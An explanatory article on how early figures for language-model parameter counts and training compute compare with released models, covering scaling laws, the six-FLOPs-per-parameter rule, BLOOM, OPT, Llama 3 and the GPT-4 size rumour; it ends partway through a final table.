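# How planned parameter counts and training compute change before an AI model is released

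## Model size, training compute and the stages of a plan

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before it. With further training it can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. People usually describe its scale by the number of parameters, which are the numbers the model stores, and the training compute, which is the amount of arithmetic used to set them. Both figures often circulate months or years before the model is released. Outsiders guess at them, employees leak them, executives announce them, and a few open projects publish them on the day training begins. The released model may be about as large as the early figure or ten times smaller, and some planned models are released under another name or not at all. Early figures have accumulated since 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3 and other groups set out to build open copies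 of it.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A language model gives each possible next token a probability. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08 after the phrase "So long and thanks for". Jurafsky and Martin call the first stage of training pretraining. In this stage, the model repeatedly predicts tokens across vast amounts of text.

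The loss measures how bad the predictions are. If the next word is "all", the loss is minus the natural logarithm of its predicted probability, 0.44, or about 0.8. If it is "that", the loss is about 2.5. The average over a large body of text is the model's loss, and training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to lower it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along smooth curves as parameters, tokens or compute grow. Researchers call a formula fitted to such a curve a scaling law. In their law for size alone, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Scaling laws also guide the choice of a model's size. The usual aim is a compute-optimal model, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) defines as the one whose mix of parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss for a given compute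 budget.

In a dense model, the simplest design, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those that process any one token. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, gives the example of Mixtral-8x7B, with 47 billion total and about 13 billion active parameters. The gap is much wider in newer models. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company MiniMax in which 8 of 256 experts handle each token, with 229.9 billion total and 9.8 billion active parameters. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters,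 a ratio of about 33 to 1. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about the next model's compute from a rumour that it will have "two trillion parameters", unless the source also knows how many of them are active.

### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. When a token passes forward through the model, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs 2 FLOPs per parameter. The training program then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change. Kaplan and colleagues put the cost of this backward pass at about twice that of the forward pass, which adds 4 FLOPs. The total is about 6 per parameter per token:

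pretraining compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Take an invented model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOPs. If the model is a mixture of experts with a trillion total parameters, the answer stays the same, and anyone who put the trillion into the formula would get a figure ten times too high. Here is the rule for three real models whose developers disclosed the inputs:

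| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Compute by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | 29.2 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |

The rule is approximate because it omits most of the compute used by attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. This compute grows with the length of the text. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), justified the omission on the grounds that attention typically took less than 10% of the compute in the models it covered. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues checked the rule on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.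 The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. They warn that the rule would need replacing if developers trained mainly on sequences of 100,000 tokens or more.

Outsiders who know nothing of the architecture can still estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed achieved. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at close to 10^15 FLOPs per second, so 10,000 of them at 40% utilisation would finish the invented model in about 17 days. Erben and colleagues report that, after a run, this method usually agrees with the parameter method to within a factor of two. Estimates made before a run are much less precise, because utilisation can range from 20% to 60% and large runs usually last two to four months, by their figures. Someone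 who knows only that a company will train on 100,000 H100s could therefore reasonably estimate anything from about 1 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOPs.

### The final run and everything around it

Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model reasons and acts. Developers fine-tune the model on good examples, and then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the scale of AI models, reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that most language models until about September 2024 used 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Pretraining therefore accounted for nearly all of those models' training compute.

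That shortcut has become risky. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the full development of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.05 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Post-training specific to the reasoning version took about 97,000 more, compared with about 7,000 for the ordinary instruction-following version. Most of the energy in the reasoning version's post-training went into generating attempts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each. Planners can calculate pretraining compute from two numbers, but reinforcement learning compute depends on how many attempts the model will need and how long they will run, which developers learn largely by trying.

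Training compute is the FLOPs used in the final run, including both pretraining and post-training. Development compute also includes experiments and abandoned runs, and is usually several times larger. For Olmo 3, the final runs took 1.49 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 18%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The shares of FLOPs are probably somewhat higher, since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. The OpenAI figure relies on an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. That estimate excludes "derisking runs", the trial runs before a big one, from the final-run cost.

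No fixed multiplier converts a model's final training compute into the total compute used to develop it. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the internal training logs of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Total compute was about 6.5 times the final training compute for Moshi's text component, which followed a fairly standard recipe, and around 40 times for the main speech model, which was new. So a report that a company has used some amount of compute on its next model is poor evidence about the model's training compute, especially if the design is unusual. Plans can also change during training. When a company abandons a large run halfway, what it had planned as training compute becomes development compute for something else.

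### What a developer knows, and when

A plan becomes definite over roughly a year. Erben and colleagues identify six points in that time when a developer learns more about the final compute. Because companies disclose little about their process, they inferred the sequence partly from the economics of such large investments. They describe the timings as approximate.

| Stage | Timing | What the developer knows |
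|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate parameter count, the most compute available |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Settings tested on small runs |
| Resource commitment | Up to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed chips |
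| Training start | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| Training completion | After 2 to 6 months | The final figure |

An early figure can be wrong just because its source saw an early version of the plan. A cluster under construction limits the compute, and a developer may have only a rough idea of the parameter count until the scaling experiments end.

Planned figures are of four kinds. An outside guess comes from someone without access to the plan, such as an analyst who extrapolates from earlier models. A leak comes from someone who has, or says they have, inside knowledge, and its reliability depends on which stage of the plan that person saw and how long ago. An announced target is what the developer states in public before the model exists, and executives sometimes choose it with investors or rivals in mind. A launch configuration is the architecture, number of tokens and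 chips with which a training run begins. It is the firmest of the four, though developers can still extend a run, stop it early or restart it with changes.

Figures for a released model come either from its developer or from outside estimates. In *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database of models, Epoch AI gives each entry a confidence label that stands for a 90% range. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. Where such reports are missing, Epoch AI may infer compute from a model's benchmark scores. It advises leaving those entries out of studies of how compute relates to benchmarks, because the estimates already assume such a relationship.

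### The drift ratio

The drift ratio is the released figure divided by the planned figure for the same quantity. A model planned at 10^25 FLOPs and released at 5 × 10^24 has a drift ratio of 0.5, and a ratio of 1 means no change. The ratio is misleading if the two figures measure different things. For example, dividing the active parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by a correct leak of its total parameters would give a ratio of 0.03 for a model that had not changed. Compute figures can be mismatched too. The main training-compute field in Epoch AI's database covers pretraining, with fine-tuning in a separate column, while a developer's announcement may cover both.

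Ratios should be averaged on a logarithmic scale. Suppose one model uses half its planned compute and another uses double. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their ordinary average is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that plans tend to grow by a quarter. On a base-10 logarithmic scale the two changes are −0.3 and +0.3, and they cancel. Percentage errors are also lopsided. A guess ten times too high is off by 900% of the true value and a guess ten times too low by only 90%, so scoring by percentage error favours low guesses. Tofallis (2021), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, describes this bias and examines the logarithm of prediction over actual value as a remedy. The drift ratio is the inverse of that fraction, so its logarithm has the same size but the opposite sign.

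The drift ratio can differ from 1 because the developer changed the plan or because the early figure was wrong about it. When the early figure comes from a launch configuration and the developer discloses the released figure, almost all of the drift is real change. When the early figure is an outside guess, much of the drift may be error in the guess, and the ratio could be 0.1 even if the developer never changed the plan. If the released figure is itself an estimate, accurate only to within a factor of 3, a drift ratio of 2 is also compatible with no change.

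### Matching a plan to a model

To compute a drift ratio, one must first decide which released model the plan was for. For example, a company might plan a model called Heron 5 with 2 × 10^26 FLOPs, finish the run, find the results disappointing, and sell the model as Heron 4.5. Half a year later, it releases a model from a smaller run of 4 × 10^25 FLOPs as Heron 5. The drift ratio is 1 if the plan is matched to the training run, because the company trained what it had planned, and 0.2 if the plan is matched to the name. The same problem arises with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks was likely an attempt at GPT-5.

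Now suppose that the company finds the large model too expensive to serve, keeps it in-house, and uses its outputs to train a model a tenth of the size, which it sells as Heron 5. The planned run took place, but it has no released figure. If the plan and the release are matched by name, the drift ratio for parameters is 0.1. Epoch AI raises the question of whether the small model's training compute should include the large one's, but leaves it open. Erben and colleagues suggest that when a teacher model is frozen and only generates training signals for another model, only the compute used to generate those signals should count. Under the definitions above, the large model's own training is part of the small model's development compute.

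If the company drops the large model altogether, there is no ratio to record. Zero can't stand in for it because zero has no logarithm, and leaving the model out makes plans look steadier than they were, so dropped models need to be counted separately.

The comparisons below match models by training run where the run is known and by product name otherwise, with the method noted in each case. Matching by name is less reliable because a company can choose the name after seeing how the model turned out.

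## How compute budgets set parameter counts, 2020 to 2024

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and for two years after OpenAI described it in 2020, groups that wanted an open equivalent usually aimed for that number. EleutherAI, Meta and the BigScience project each tried to build one and published enough about their runs to compare the plan with the result. In March 2022, while BigScience's model was still training, a new scaling law replaced the one that had made such large models look sensible.

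### The scaling law of 2020

A planner with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between parameters and tokens. By the rule of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens the model can process. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into size. They estimated that the best model for a given budget was very large, saw relatively little text, and stopped training well before its loss levelled off. In their fit, the best parameter count grows as compute to the power 0.73, and tokens grow as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model therefore has 5.4 times the parameters and trains on 1.9 times the tokens.

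The big models of the period were largely consistent with this advice. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists several others. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

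### Two attempts at GPT-3's size

EleutherAI, a largely volunteer collective, wanted to match GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, but the model it released in early 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B, has 20 billion. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) does not spell out why they chose that size, but their hardware is probably the reason. They had 96 Nvidia A100 chips, provided by the cloud company CoreWeave, and each ran at about 117 trillion FLOPs per second. At that speed, training a 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, as was done for GPT-3, would have taken about 325 days even with no failures, while the 20-billion-parameter model needed about 58 days.

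Against the original aim, the drift ratio is 0.11 for parameters and 0.18 for compute. That aim was only an aspiration, because the engineers lacked the chips to carry it out, and the parameter count did not change once the run began. A coding mistake gave each layer two separate normalisation steps instead of the intended shared one, and the engineers discovered it too late in training to restart. They also let the run continue into a second pass over its dataset because the loss on held-out text was still falling. It ended after 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or roughly 470 billion tokens.

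In Meta's *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) set out to match the size and rough performance of the GPT-3 models, and they copied most of GPT-3's settings to reduce the risk of instability. A core team of five engineers calculated that training a 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens would take 33 days of uninterrupted training on about 1,000 A100s. They allowed about three months for the project. Meta published the engineers' full daily logbook, which is 114 pages long according to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, with the release announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*.

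The engineers tried ten configurations in October 2021. They launched an eleventh as the main run in early November, saw instabilities within a few hundred steps, and patched it repeatedly. In mid-November they abandoned it and started again with settings as close to GPT-3's as they could get. Over the two months of training, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers replaced over 100 machines. Zhang and colleagues estimate that there were also more than 70 automatic restarts. The loss diverged several times, rising when it should have fallen. Each time, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters.

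The technical note *OPT 175B* dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, or 63 calendar days. Susan Zhang, the lead engineer, has put it at 56. The difference may come from the abandoned November attempt, though this seems to be unconfirmed. The run included 33 days of computing, so it lasted 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as the computing alone. The parameter count did not change, and the token count ended close to the plan. An outsider who multiplied the number of chips by their speed and by 63 days would have overestimated the compute by nearly a factor of two.

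OPT-175B's compute figure can mislead in a second way. The same note gives 4.30 × 10^23 FLOPs, while the rule of 6 gives 3.15 × 10^23, probably because the two figures count different things. Le Scao and colleagues distinguish "model" FLOPs, which come from the rule, from "hardware" FLOPs, which include arithmetic that the chips repeat to save memory. For their own run they expected 150 hardware FLOPs for every 100 model FLOPs. Comparing a planned figure in model FLOPs with a released figure in hardware FLOPs can therefore give a drift ratio of about 1.4 even if the run went exactly as planned.

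Larger clusters fail more often but lose less time to each failure. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) cites 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, for Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on about 16,000 H100 chips. Automation handled 99% of them.

### BLOOM: from GPU-hours to 176 billion parameters

BigScience was an open collaboration of several hundred researchers, with the company Hugging Face at its centre. It received 18 weeks on part of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Its planners published every step they took to get from that grant to the size of their model, BLOOM.

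| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 machines with 8 A100s each (4 more held as spares) | 384 chips |
| 18 weeks of continuous use | 1,161,216 GPU-hours |
| At 100 trillion model FLOPs per second per chip | 4,838 petaFLOP-days |
| After a safety margin for downtime | 4,500 petaFLOP-days, or 3.9 × 10^23 FLOPs |
| Best model under the group's own scaling law | 392 billion parameters, 165 billion tokens |
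| Size that allows 300 to 400 billion tokens | About 160 to 200 billion parameters |
| Final choice | 176 billion parameters |

(A petaFLOP-day is 10^15 FLOPs per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs.)

Le Scao and colleagues derived the scaling law in the fifth row from small models they trained themselves, and it agreed with the 2020 law. They treated its answer only as an upper limit on parameters. BLOOM had to learn 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and the rarer ones would have received very little training with the 165 billion tokens the law implied. So they first set the number of tokens at 300 to 400 billion and let the budget determine the parameter count. They benchmarked 20 configurations within the resulting range and picked the one with 176 billion parameters because it ran about 3% faster than a deeper one of nearly the same size.

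BLOOM's dataset held about 341 billion tokens, and the developers planned to train for that many. During training, DeepMind published the Chinchilla results, which indicated that models of this size needed far more text. Shrinking the model would have meant starting over, so the developers could adjust only the number of tokens. According to *BLOOM* (2022), they trained on another 25 billion tokens of repeated data, for a total of 366 billion. They had allowed for extra training by setting the learning rate to decay over 410 billion tokens, in case they had enough compute.

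By the rule of 6, the finished run used 3.87 × 10^23 FLOPs, or 4,480 petaFLOP-days, compared with the planned 4,500. It took 1,082,990 GPU-hours, 93% of the allocation, and averaged 99 trillion model FLOPs per second per chip, compared with the 100 trillion the planners had assumed. The drift ratio for compute is therefore almost exactly 1, even though the developers added 7% more tokens partway through, because the extra tokens used budgeted compute that would otherwise have gone unused.

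BLOOM's training ran much more smoothly than OPT-175B's. One or two chips failed each week, and spare machines took over automatically. Foreman and colleagues list frequent loss spikes for BLOOM, but its developers record only one. The developers had seen instability earlier, in trial runs of a 104-billion-parameter model, and suspected a 16-bit number format that overflows easily. For the final run they switched to a format with a much wider range. Meta kept OPT-175B's parameters in the older format, which may explain some of its training problems.

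### Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They described the results with a formula for the loss in terms of N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of training tokens:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model and dataset, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having seen too little text. The fit to the 400 models supplies the constants. With compute fixed, N × D is also fixed, so a larger N shrinks the second term and enlarges the third. Calculus puts the lowest loss at the point where

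α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

When the two exponents are equal, this condition gives the same ratio of D to N for every budget, so parameters and tokens should each grow with the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found very nearly this relationship, with each doubling of the parameters calling for a doubling of the tokens. Ten times the compute then means 3.2 times as many of each, whereas the 2020 law would have given 5.4 times the parameters. A planner scaling up from GPT-3 with a hundred times its compute would have chosen about 5 trillion parameters under the old law and about 500 billion under the new one.

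DeepMind tested the finding by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much training compute as Gopher, which was four times its size, and beat it across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. It also outperformed Megatron-Turing NLG, which had over seven times as many parameters and used more compute.

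Papers differ on why the 2020 law overrated size. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to extrapolation from the early stages of training. Le Scao and colleagues, who had reproduced the 2020 result with their own models, attributed it to ignoring the learning-rate schedule, as Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes most of the error to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and they worked with small models, where the table is a large share of the whole. In the BLOOM family, for example, the table makes up about 46% of the smallest model, which has 559 million parameters, and 2% of the largest. When the paper simulated the Chinchilla study at small scale with the table left out, it got an exponent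 close to the old 0.73. This explanation is the most convincing of these because it reproduces the error, though the learning-rate schedule may have contributed.

### The sizing formula and Llama 3

Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters is 20, and it became a rule of thumb. With D = 20N, the compute rule turns into a formula for the size of a model:

compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

N = √(compute / 120)

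The last column below shows the size the formula gives for the compute each model used. For consistency, every compute figure comes from the rule of 6.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOPs) | Size by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 51 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 65 billion |
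| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 85 billion |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 472 billion | 24 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 22 billion |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 57 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 563 billion |

GPT-NeoX-20B was close to compute-optimal, although EleutherAI planned it before the Chinchilla results existed. BLOOM was three times too large. Le Scao and colleagues acknowledge this, and they put the Chinchilla recommendation for their budget at about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The Chinchilla formula assumes that enough data is available, and they say they would have struggled to follow it even with hindsight because they did not have a trillion tokens of good multilingual text.

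The last row departs from the rule, even though developers knew it by 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) starts from a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, for which the rule gives 563 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens. Meta's own fit gave 402 billion parameters and about 16.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters.

Part of the gap comes from differences in data and model design. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter came from DeepMind's own models and text, and none of the models in the fit had many more than 16 billion parameters. Meta repeated the exercise with its own text, tokenizer and architecture, and found that the best number of tokens grows slightly faster than the square root of compute, with an exponent of about 0.53. The best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore rises by about a third when compute increases a hundredfold. Llama 3 405B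 used about 65 times as much compute as Chinchilla.

The gap also matters less than it appears to, because the loss hardly changes near its minimum. If both exponents in the loss formula are one third, which is roughly where published fits put them, then spending the same compute on a 405-billion-parameter model instead of the ideal 563 billion raises the removable part of the loss (everything except E) by about 0.6%. Two careful teams with slightly different data could easily arrive at sizes this far apart. Meta's researchers noted that the minimum gets flatter as compute budgets grow, so they felt free to round 402 billion parameters to 405 billion.

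In an interview published on 18 April 2024, the day Meta released the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a 405-billion-parameter model was still in training. Meta released it on 23 July as Llama 3.1 405B. The drift ratio for parameters is exactly 1, whether one matches by training run or by product, treating Llama 3 and 3.1 as the same product. This is expected because Zuckerberg was describing a launch configuration, so it is not evidence that announcements made before a training run are as reliable.

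### Smaller models, longer training

The compute-optimal size does not account for the cost of running the model after release, when the developer pays for every token that users read or generate. Running a model takes about 2 FLOPs per active parameter for each token, so halving the active parameters roughly halves that cost. *EfficientLLM* (2025), a survey, notes that Chinchilla was cheaper to fine-tune and faster to run than larger models of similar quality. Developers who expect heavy use can train a model smaller than the compute-optimal size and compensate with extra training tokens.

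If both exponents in the loss formula are again one third, the size term and the data term are equal at the optimum. Halving the parameters raises the size term by 26%, since the cube root of 2 is 1.26. To keep the loss the same, the data term has to fall by 26%, which takes about 2.47 times as many tokens. Training compute then rises by only 23%, because it is proportional to parameters times tokens.

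| Parameters, relative to the optimum | Tokens needed for the same loss | Training compute | Compute per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.23 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 14 | 3.6 | 1/4 |
| 1/8 | No number of tokens is enough | | |

Training a model modestly smaller than the optimum therefore takes little extra compute, but going far below the optimum soon becomes impossible. If the optimum is 563 billion parameters, halving it adds about 9 × 10^24 FLOPs to training and saves about 5.6 × 10^11 FLOPs on each token in use. The savings offset the extra training compute after roughly 16 trillion tokens. A service with 100 million daily users who each account for 1,000 tokens would reach that total in a little over five months. These figures ignore that chips often run further below their peak speed when serving users than when training, which would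 shorten that time.

Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on far more text than the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Its April 2024 announcement put that amount at about 200 billion tokens and reported that the model was still improving at 15 trillion, almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. Meta's researchers wrote that a larger model could reach the same quality with less training compute, but that people generally prefer the smaller one because it is much more efficient to run. At 405 billion parameters, Meta had less reason to use extra training compute to keep the model small, since that size was close to the optimum in its own scaling-law fit and few users could run the model on their own hardware anyway.

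For early figures, this means that a compute budget gives a rough upper limit on the size of a dense model. Developers who care about running costs will choose a smaller model, and how much smaller depends on how many users they expect, which outsiders rarely know.

### What has changed since 2024

The Chinchilla result has held up, although doubts remained about its fit, partly because the original paper was ambiguous about how many parameters its models had. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compares three ways to read the model sizes, which differ by as much as 15%, and finds that the choice makes little difference to the recommended ratio. That ratio, 20 training tokens per parameter, is now interpreted more narrowly. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats it as optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget, and describes models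 far above it as deliberately overtrained so that they are cheap to run. Developers with enough compute fit the loss formula to small runs on their own data, as Meta did, and can also use those runs to help forecast the loss of the big one.

Mixture-of-experts models have done more damage to the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues derived their ratio from dense models. A mixture-of-experts model can store what it has learned in all its parameters, including those that add nothing to the compute for a given token, so it is unclear which count belongs in the formula. The three mixture-of-experts models from the earlier compute table give a sense of the problem:

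| Model | Size by the formula | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 284 billion | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 670 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 144 billion | 13 billion | 284 billion | 2,500 | 113 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 119 billion | 9.8 billion | 229.9 billion | 3,000 | 127 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has almost exactly 20 tokens per total parameter. This is probably a coincidence rather than evidence that total parameters are the right count to use, because the other two models have more than 100. For all three models, the formula's answer falls between the active and total counts and is far from both. Someone who knew only the planned compute and applied the formula would have guessed a size 1.4 times too large for Llama 3 405B. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the guess would have been nearly six times the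 active count and about a sixth of the total.

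## Guesses about GPT-4's size, 2021 to 2023

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the most widely repeated figure for its size was 100 trillion parameters, about 570 times the size of GPT-3. The head of a chip company had given that figure to a magazine a year and a half earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied it within weeks and again in January 2023. OpenAI has never published a parameter count for GPT-4, but leaks since the release put it at about 1.8 trillion.

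### Where 100 trillion came from

In August 2021, Wired published Will Knight's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, about new hardware from Cerebras, a start-up that makes unusually large chips. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told Knight, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," and added that the model would not be ready for several years. This counts as a leak, but Feldman's knowledge was secondhand and OpenAI had not yet trained the model.

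Feldman also had a commercial interest in very large models. Cerebras was advertising a system that could run a model of 120 trillion parameters, about a hundred times larger than any that existed. Feldman conceded that nobody had trained one, and his engineers had tested the system with synthetic parameters. In its announcement that week, Cerebras (2021) called the product "brain-scale" and put the human brain at about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so the company was already using the 100 trillion figure for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's plans. It is unclear whether Feldman was repeating a real target, a remark about a model far in the future, or this comparison with the brain.

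The 100 trillion figure spread mainly through people who had not spoken to Feldman. *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters* (Romero, 2021), published on 11 September 2021, put the figure in its headline but dropped the word "about". The article drew around 100,000 views, mostly from Google searches. In *Rumor*, on OpenAI's developer forum, the user daveshapautomator took the figure as a sign that superhuman intelligence might be a few years off, and others replied with Altman's denial. Romero later apologised in *GPT-4*, in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, noting that he had also changed Feldman's "several years" to "a few years" and that Feldman may have meant a later model.

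Romero's correction, published in April 2022, reached about 200,000 views, twice as many as the original article, but it didn't stop the rumour. A blogger reposted the original that November. ChatGPT came out at the end of the same month and brought in a huge new audience, and two images of a tiny GPT-3 beside an enormous GPT-4 drew about 5 million views on Twitter. The images may have a separate origin. In March 2023 a podcaster told Altman that they came from a lecture the podcaster himself had given in 2020, in which he compared parameters with the brain's synapses and carelessly called the brain-sized model GPT-4.

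### What Altman said

In September 2021 Altman answered questions at an online meetup of about 250 people, mostly from LessWrong, a web forum where AI is a major topic. Nobody recorded the meetup, but one attendee posted notes, which were taken down at Altman's request after The Decoder's *OpenAI* had summarised them. According to the notes, Altman said that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need significantly more compute, that it would improve through better data, better algorithms and more precise fine-tuning, and that OpenAI was not aiming for 100 trillion parameters. Some attendees complained that the notes presented hedged answers as definite claims. But one of them remembered the remarks on size similarly, and recalled Altman saying that the big changes would be in the model's structure.

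Altman has said that OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. If the training run lasted the usual two to four months, he made the remarks in the notes five to nine months before it began, when the parameter count was probably still approximate. At least one part of the plan changed afterwards, since the notes describe GPT-4 as a text-only model and the released model also accepts images.

By January 2023 the model existed, so Altman knew its size. In an interview at an event held by the venture capital newsletter StrictlyVC, he called the 100-trillion claim "complete bullshit", as Futurism reported. Tech Monitor quoted him as saying that the rumour mill had been going "for six months at this volume". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the circulating image on 20 January, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*.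 Neither gave another number. The denial was consistent with a model of 200 billion parameters or one of 10 trillion, but some people on social media took it to mean that GPT-4 would be about the size of GPT-3.

### What has come out since the release

The Decoder reported that OpenAI withheld GPT-4's parameter count and training data, citing the "competitive environment". Later in March, the news site Semafor put the model at 1 trillion parameters. In June, George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the software library PyTorch, said he might have heard the same.

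In July, Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023) gave a more detailed account. The technical details were behind a paywall, but readers soon copied them onto Twitter. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists about 1.8 trillion total parameters, 16 experts of about 111 billion each, two of them used for each token, and about 13 trillion training tokens. Hotz had given 8 experts of 220 billion each, but his total of 1.76 trillion nearly matches the 1.78 trillion in 16 experts of 111 billion. The copied details also include about 55 billion parameters that every token passes through. Adding two experts gives roughly 280 billion active parameters per token.

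Applying the rule of 6 to the leaked figures gives 6 × 2.8 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13, or 2.2 × 10^25 FLOPs. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 2.1 × 10^25, which Epoch labels speculative. But the hardware reports behind Epoch's estimate may have the same source as the parameter figures, in which case the agreement would show only that the leak is internally consistent.

| Quantity | GPT-3 (disclosed) | GPT-4 | Growth |
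|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 1.8 trillion (leak) | 10 times |
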